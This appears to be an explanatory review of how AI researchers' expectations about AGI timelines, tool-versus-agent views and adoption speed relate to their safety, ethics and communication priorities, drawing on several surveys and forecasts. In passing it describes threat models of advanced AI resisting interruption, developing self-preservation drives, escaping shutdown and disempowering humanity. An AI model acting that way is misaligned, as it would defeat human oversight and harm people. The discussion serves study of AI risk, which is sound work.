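# How AI researchers' expectations about the future of AI shape their priorities in safety, ethics and communication

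## What researchers disagree about and which practices are at stake

AI researchers disagree about how far AI will advance, how soon, and whether people will stay in control of it. They also disagree about what responsible AI work involves, with some studying how to keep future systems under human control and others testing existing systems for discrimination. Researchers' expectations about AI are connected to their views on responsible work, but evidence is needed to show how closely.

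Competent researchers who all want responsible AI can still set different priorities because they expect different futures. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A researcher who expects it that soon may well conclude that time is short, and work on methods for controlling very capable systems before anyone builds them. Others expect AI to remain a kind of software, useful and sometimes harmful, that firms and hospitals adopt over decades. A researcher with that view has little reason to study machines that may be a generation away, and may choose instead to examine the programs that already rank job applicants. Of two widely read texts from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research, is close to the first view, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI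 as Normal Technology* is close to the second.

Researchers can disagree about the future of AI without being careless or ill-informed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Their review synthesises other people's work. They used language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it.

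### Five questions inside a trajectory view

A researcher's *trajectory view* is their set of expectations about how AI will develop. It combines their answers to five questions, none of which settles the others: when AGI will arrive, whether it will arrive at all, whether progress will be continuous, whether advanced systems will be tools or agents with drives of their own, and how fast society will adopt them.

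In this field, a *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI will arrive. People often report only the median, and they do not all have the same level in mind. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Wording alone can move the answers by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers who replied to the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098.

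Some researchers doubt that present methods will ever lead to AGI, even with *scaling*, which means training the same kinds of model with more data and computing power. Defenders of scaling point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, holds that today's language models lack a model of the world and the ability to plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. Others reject the question because AI's abilities are so uneven that they see no single threshold for AGI. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition of AGI that requires AI to do every task is still coherent, though they grant that unevenness makes progress hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20%.

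*Continuity* is the expectation that AI will improve in steps small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. In 2018, the safety researcher Paul Christiano defined gradual progress as economic output doubling over four years before it first doubles over one. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but people would still see weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrived. Researchers who doubt continuity argue that if AI systems come to do most AI research, each generation will speed up development of the next, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks, perhaps inside one company before outsiders notice. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress even after AI has automated research. The disagreement matters for choosing safety projects because gradual progress would let researchers learn from failures that do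 limited damage, while after a jump, methods that worked on older systems may fail the first time they really matter.

Whether people can control an advanced system depends a good deal on whether it is a tool or an agent. A tool stops once it has carried out its task, while an agent pursues goals over time and may resist interruption that would defeat them. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with human extinction from AI. MIRI concludes from the agent view that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be motivated to disempower and wipe out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could excel in many cognitive domains, and so qualify as AGI under an economic definition, without the independent pursuit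 of goals that raises the safety concern.

Researchers who expect advanced AI equally soon can still set different priorities, because they disagree about how hard it will be to control. A hypothetical researcher might expect AI to do most paid desk work by 2029, but also expect these systems to have no aims beyond the job in hand, to stop when a person stops them, and to fail in ways that ordinary testing reveals. She would spend little time on preventing an AI takeover and would worry more about who gets to use such systems and about the people whose jobs they replace. Someone who shared her date but expected agents with drives of their own would treat 2029 as a deadline for *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

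Researchers also disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. People who expect slow adoption answer that signing up for a tool is a much smaller change than reorganising a business around it. They can also cite a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced developers using the coding tools of early 2025 worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Capability and adoption can advance at different speeds, so forecasts that seem to conflict are sometimes compatible. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.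 The speed of adoption also matters to people who never think about AGI, because rapid use of mediocre systems would spread present harms widely even if AI stopped improving.

### Three families of practices

*Responsible-AI practices* are what researchers do to make AI safe and beneficial. They fall into three families: safety, ethics and communication.

Safety practices aim to prevent failures, misuse and loss of control. They include alignment research, testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and withholding a model or limiting who may use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework under which the company adds safeguards when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities.

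Ethics practices address fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems in use do to people. A researcher might check whether a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, or document where a training dataset came from and who labelled it. Refusing a harmful system can also be an ethics practice. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on technology with marginalised communities, holds that people should refuse such systems even when they are technically feasible.

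Communication practices concern what researchers tell the public, policymakers and one another. They include publishing a forecast, wording a warning, challenging hype (claims about AI that go beyond the evidence) and deciding how much evidence to disclose. In a November 2026 case about disclosure, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which a co-founder said was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

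*AI safety* and *AI ethics* are also the names of two research communities. People in AI safety focus mainly on failures, misuse and loss of control of increasingly capable systems, while people in AI ethics focus mainly on fairness, accountability and harm from AI in use. The labels are misleading if taken literally, since a biased medical system is unsafe and human extinction is an ethical matter. According to Mother Jones, a small circle of nonprofits that chiefly fear existential risk (human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future) has nearly monopolised the term "AI safety".

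Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into idealised positions and suggest what each one implies for strategy and policy.

| Outlook | Main assumption | Expected date | Priorities that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Present designs suffice with small improvements, and AI speeds up AI research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Urgent investment in safety; preparation for rapid social change |
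| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling continues to help, but AGI needs some new designs | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity; close watch on key indicators |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Governance of narrow AI; avoiding the cost of over-preparation |
| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but institutions adopt slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Keeping capability and impact apart; labour policy that reacts to events |

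The table shows what would be reasonable given each outlook. Sarma and colleagues did not observe what people with these outlooks do, and they warn that a forecast is only one input to a decision. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and act differently because they weigh security against innovation differently.

The role of values is especially visible in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of the MIRI text with the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's statement of research philosophy. MIRI fears superintelligence, so it calls for an international halt or strict regulation. Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance and sees regulation as the obstacle. DAIR's priorities start from a commitment to justice for people whom technology already harms, not from a different date for AGI, and someone could keep that commitment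 under almost any timeline. One manifesto for each camp is thin evidence about individual researchers, but it is enough to show that a person's priorities can come from something other than their view of AI's trajectory.

### The spread of forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also questions *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments on world events.

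The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

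Quoting "2050" alone therefore makes the panel sound more confident than it was. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the overall chance reaches one half somewhere between those years. Although they expect AGI late, these experts on average gave a 70% chance that AI's impact will be at least comparable to that of electricity by 2040.

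The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other end, and its forecasts have moved in both directions. In late 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The change came from a new estimate that the length of coding task AI can manage was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before.

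The larger change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings from Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%.

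A large revision to the forecasts depends on one estimate, and outsiders cannot inspect its most important data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that OpenAI and Google's figures on real research work show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He still thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it collapses when events take longer. As his view shows, someone's median date can be a poor guide to what they will do, since a substantial chance of an early date may be reason enough to prepare for it.

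Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 arises because the forecasts concern different milestones. A company could automate its own research well before anyone sells a system that meets the institute's test for every occupation at a limited cost. The panel also answered before METR's November findings. But the two groups do disagree about automating all white-collar work, which is close to what the institute asked about. The AI Futures authors give it substantial odds before 2028, while the median panellist gives only a one-in-four chance by 2039, even assuming AGI comes this century. Recent experience somewhat favours the faster side, though 18 months of faster progress cannot settle a question about 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over those 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated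 progress most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

### How expectations direct work in the present

Sociologists have long studied how talk about a technology's future changes what people do now, in a field called the *sociology of expectations*. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), van Lente (1993) shows how companies use stories about the future to create markets and groups with a stake in them, while Borup and colleagues (2006) argue that promising a technology draws in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. For example, when someone with standing announces that a technology is coming, investors who believe it provide money, students choose the subject, and officials start to plan for it. With more people and equipment at work, the technology advances faster than it would have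 without the announcement.

Moore's Law became what Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He noticed that computer chips were improving at a regular rate, the semiconductor industry planned around that rate, and firms worked to keep up with it for fear of falling behind. Something similar may be happening with AGI, though the evidence is weaker. Barkett closely read two 2024 essays, by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and found that both present AGI as inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable. Reading the essays cannot show whether they persuaded investors or researchers. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive, so the spending and the forecasts can reinforce each other without either being independent evidence.

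Researchers' expectations and practices can influence each other. A researcher may take up safety work because she expects AGI soon. She may also take a job that other people's forecasts helped to fund, and then come to share her new colleagues' timeline.

Warnings can also change the future, sometimes in a way that prevents what was forecast. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that alone wouldn't show whether the forecast had been wrong.

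## What surveys show about expectations and worries

If expectations about AI guide researchers' priorities, those who expect AGI should at least worry about different things from those who doubt it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) checked this in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, using what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They found that belief in AGI is associated with different worries, although only a minority of either group named the worries that set them apart.

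### Belief in AGI and the worry researchers name first

The team built its mailing list from 43,325 papers on AI and related subjects posted to an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team kept the 4,260 complete responses that came with a consent form, or 4.3% of the people invited. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, though the survey was only in English.

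Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, but made up only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

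Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as a concern, and much less likely to name hype. They were also more likely to name privacy, which is harder to explain, since systems far short of AGI can expose personal data.

| Worry named | AGI inevitable | AGI not inevitable | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% (about 95 people) | 1% (about 9) | 5.2 |
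| Hype | 2% (about 38) | 10% (about 89) | 9.4 |
| Privacy | 5% (about 95) | 2% (about 18) | 3.8 |

The head counts are estimates, based on the assumption that people answered the open question at the same rate whatever they thought about AGI. If so, the 3,718 answers came from about 1,900 people who thought AGI was inevitable, 890 who disagreed and 930 who took neither position.

To compare the groups, the team used a z-test, which divides the gap between two percentages by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The z values in the table come from the rounded percentages and estimated head counts. With shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, and p as the share in both groups together, the formula is:

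z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

For existential risk or alignment, p is about 104 ÷ 2,788, or 3.7%. The denominator of the formula is then 0.0077, so z is about 0.04 ÷ 0.0077, or 5.2. If the two groups were really alike, a gap that large would appear in roughly two out of ten million surveys.

The gap between the two groups is almost certainly real, but it is small. About 1,800 of the 1,900 researchers who thought AGI inevitable, or 95%, did not mention existential risk or alignment. Apart from a few who wrote that nothing worried them or gave no usable answer, they named another worry. Belief in AGI is therefore a poor guide to what worries a researcher most. Naming existential risk or alignment is a better guide to whether a researcher believes in AGI. Of the roughly 104 people in the two groups who named either, about nine in ten thought AGI inevitable, compared with two thirds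 of the two groups overall.

The undecided seem to fall in between. Hype accounted for 5.1% of all answers, so about 7% of the undecided must have named it. The same calculation gives about 4% for privacy. Rounding makes both figures approximate, but a real association explains this graded pattern more easily than a quirk of one group does.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

With 51 categories and five characteristics (gender, sector, belief in AGI, optimism and view of the public), the team had about 250 comparisons to choose from. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, chance alone would make about 13 look significant. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons corrects for this and lowers it to about 0.0002. The result for existential risk meets this stricter threshold even if rounding exaggerated the difference, since true shares of 4.5% and 1.5% would still give a p-value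 of about 0.00006. The privacy result also meets it, with a p-value of 0.00002 reported by O'Donovan and colleagues.

It is less clear what the 5% and 1% refer to. The paper labels them "existential risk/alignment", but it lists the two as separate categories, with 3.4% of answers under existential risk and 4.0% under alignment and control. If the 5% and 1% covered both categories, and the categories barely overlapped, the figure for all respondents would be about 7%. About 18% of the undecided would then have had to name one or the other, more than three times the share among believers, which seems implausible. The figures fit existential risk alone much better, with about 2% of the undecided naming it. In that case, the 5% leaves out researchers who worry about controlling AI but did not mention catastrophe. If believers named alignment as often as existential risk, up to 10% of them may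 have named at least one of the two, and the share who named neither could be as low as 90%, not 95%.

The survey's question about AGI didn't define the term, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind. It also gave no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, so a researcher who expects AGI in two hundred years could agree that it is inevitable. The answers show only whether respondents expect AGI to arrive at all, not what else they expect about how AI will develop. Researchers' worries might be more or less closely related to their timelines than to their belief that AGI is inevitable.

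The comparison also does not show that expectations cause worries. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the z-test cannot show this, yet in the same sentence they take the privacy gap as a sign that "different imaginaries of AI trajectories shape present-day concerns". "Shape" is too strong a word. Worries also varied with other characteristics. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%), and people in firms named hype more often than people in universities (7% against 4%). The privacy gap could appear without belief in AGI having any influence if believers are more common in research areas or countries where people worry more about privacy for other reasons. Bao, Calice and Brossard, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, looked for links between views of AI and political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news habits. Any of these might influence both a researcher's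 expectations and her worries.

The hype result has a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate what AI will become is likely both to reject the claim that AGI is inevitable and to complain about hype. If so, the survey measured one opinion twice, which would help explain why this gap is the largest of the three.

Researchers gave all these answers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The shares who believe in AGI or complain about hype may have changed a lot since then, but it is less clear that the association between the two views has changed.

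### Tools, agents and the wish for speed

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew reports that 29% were in favour and about 40% against. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to be in favour, and also more likely to see more benefits than risks. The first report on the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), described "a sense of technological inevitability" in the field.

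This counts against the assumption that expecting AGI leads to caution. A smaller survey may help explain it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Most of them had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and the response rate was about 10%. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from common objections in Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with AI researchers.

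Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". He contrasts it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People with that view expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

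Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI soon, while those who saw it as an agent tended to want it later or never. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it. Field uses "timelines" to mean when respondents *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it.

The two views may not correspond to two distinct groups. Field inferred them from correlations between answers to pairs of statements, and researchers spread evenly between the extremes could produce the same pattern. He chose the statements for his diagram because their correlations were the strongest, but the cut-off for including a link was a correlation of 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

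Average agreement also differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
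| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics and engineers to expect advanced AI to have drives for self-preservation, but they were much more doubtful that people could simply switch such a system off. Academics and engineers may therefore accept that advanced AI will have troublesome drives and still expect people to cope with them.

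The safety researchers in Field's survey are too few, and too similar in background, to represent their profession. His percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 answers, not 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. All nine of their averages in his full table are exact sevenths, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by one point would shift the average by 0.14. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study.

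Forty-two percent of all respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", a statement that combines a forecast with a priority. Someone who disagrees may expect AGI soon, or may expect it late and still think that preparation should begin now. A study of expectations and priorities needs to distinguish these two views, but the answers don't make that possible.

Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with quite different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). But the worry may have come before the familiarity, since people who are already worried have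 more reason to read about the subject.

As an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three contained warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of very rapid AI progress. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the magazine article did.

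Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss anything but a large effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of whether familiarity with a body of research changes minds. The result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the cause, but it does little to refute it.

The two surveys seem to disagree about whether people who are confident in AGI want it sooner. In the UCL survey, respondents who believed in AGI wanted faster progress. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, and most of them wanted it "eventually, but not soon". Both patterns make sense if people who are confident in AGI want it sooner when they expect a tool they can control, and later when they expect an agent they might not control. Most believers in the UCL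 survey may have been thinking of something like a tool, since so few of them named existential risk.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because no one in either survey was asked both questions. Belief in inevitability could also encourage haste by making restraint look futile, since a country or company that held back would only lose its place to a rival. Or enthusiasm may come first, because someone who has devoted a career to building AGI may find it easier to believe that it is coming and that people will control it.

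### Why 3% and one half are compatible

The UCL result that about 3% of researchers name existential risk as their main worry looks hard to reconcile with the latest survey by AI Impacts, a California research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu reports that 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered the relevant questions gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 25% chance. On the most general version of the question, the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

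Respondents to the UCL survey singled out one worry, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated the probability of one outcome, regardless of how it ranked among others. A hypothetical researcher might give a 10% chance to human disempowerment and be almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud on a huge scale. If she thinks more about fraud, she would be counted under malicious use in the UCL survey and among the half who see a serious chance of catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey.

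AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order as UCL's. 83% said the easier spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals.

Even within the UCL survey, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy, so the list produced figures nine to sixteen times as high. Multiplying the 3.4% for existential risk by the same factors gives a range of about 30% to 55%, which includes the AI Impacts figures of 43% and 46%. This is a crude check across two different samples, but it shows that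 the gap between the surveys need not mean that they reached researchers with different views.

The 3% for existential risk is also a narrow count. Other UCL categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 12%, since some answers fall under more than one category. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered viruses. Even on the broadest reading, most researchers named something else.

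A 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh almost any amount of fraud in expected harm, so people who really believe that number might be expected to name extinction as their first worry. Those who don't may not feel worry in proportion to such calculations, or may regard extinction as too distant or too far beyond their influence to dwell on. The probabilities they give may also not be meant literally.

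### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for probabilities is the wrong approach. They object that the 2023 AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if working on AI gave them privileged access to its future. They add that the survey's focus on probabilities reveals little about diversity or uncertainty among researchers and leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

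Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had answered criticisms of this kind in *FAQ* in October 2025, after the team's first report but before the UCL paper appeared. She grants that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but she thinks they are still worth having for two reasons. First, the answers disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Second, policymakers have to guess what a technology will do whether they rush it or regulate it, and the rough estimates of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

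Grace also defends the survey's methods, and some of her criticisms of UCL are fair. In 2023 AI Impacts paid its respondents, which UCL did not, and left risk out of its invitation so that worried people would have no special reason to reply. It heard from 15% of the researchers it contacted, about twice UCL's rate, counting everyone who began either survey. Grace also criticises UCL for dropping a fifth of its completed surveys, but AI Impacts dropped nearly a quarter of the replies in its next round, mainly because it had invited those people by mistake. It had invited 19,874 people in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies. Her complaint that UCL's choice of whom to survey was not transparent has less force now that the 2026 paper describes it.

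In the 2023 survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is the survey's best evidence against the suspicion that people who fear AI were more likely to reply, since activists are unlikely to account for that group's answers. Very few people left the survey when they reached the questions about risk, which also weakens the suspicion.

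The survey is more open to criticism over what its numbers mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in early 2024 presented the 2023 results as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The question also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, and Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Small changes in presentation can also greatly affect the answers. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher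 than those of the rest.

Forecasts of dates are also unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey in full. Half the respondents gave the year by which machines would have a given probability of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. If wording can double a timeline, any single answer is a poor measure of what a researcher expects, and a survey that relies on such answers will tend to underestimate the link between expectations and priorities.

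The UCL survey has the same difficulty, because asking whether AGI is inevitable also asks for a forecast. Its question is vaguer than AI Impacts' because it gives no definition, date or probability. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, but half of the same respondents thought AGI was inevitable. The open answers show what researchers are thinking about now rather than what they expect AI to become.

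### Support for safety research

AI Impacts has also repeatedly asked about the priority of AI safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, not at making them more capable. They asked how much society should prioritise it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The answers can be compared with the forecasts from the same surveys.

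| Survey | Even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | Want safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 72% |

Researchers' support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while their expected date for advanced AI moved by one year. Over the next year, that date moved 13 years closer, but support barely changed. If shorter timelines were the main reason for the support, the large rise should have come in 2023.

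Different people answered each survey, and only 167 answered this question in 2016, though sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The question's wording limits the comparison more, because respondents rated how much priority safety research should have relative to its current priority, and safety received far more public attention in 2023 than in 2022. The steady 70% could therefore mean that researchers' ambitions for the field grew along with it. Even so, the figures suggest that many researchers came to favor more safety research between 2016 and 2022 for reasons other than when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

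The definition is broad enough that people with almost any view of AI's future could accept it. For example, a researcher who thinks AGI is impossible but wants more work on making medical software reliable would count as a supporter. Adding an example about bias to the question in 2023 made no difference to the answers.

Respondents to the 2023 survey were less enthusiastic when asked about a specific problem with advanced AI. They read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Just over half (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

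The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also asked its members about both expectations and priorities, and received 475 responses. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If everyone answered both questions, as few as 53% of respondents could have held both views. Respondents who doubted scaling could also still think AGI inevitable, since new methods might succeed where larger models fail. The question about priorities concerned what respondents favoured, not what they worked on.

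*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave their views over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts judged that if AI development continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for catastrophe was far lower than extinction, for example a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. With practical safeguards, the number of risks above 10% fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

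That list includes worries typical of both AI safety and AI ethics, which suggests that experts asked about the next five years can worry about both. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts rated risks, vulnerability and responsibility, but not their own research, so someone could rank the centralisation of power as the gravest danger and hold governments responsible for it while continuing to work on computer vision.

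## Whether a change of forecast changes what researchers do

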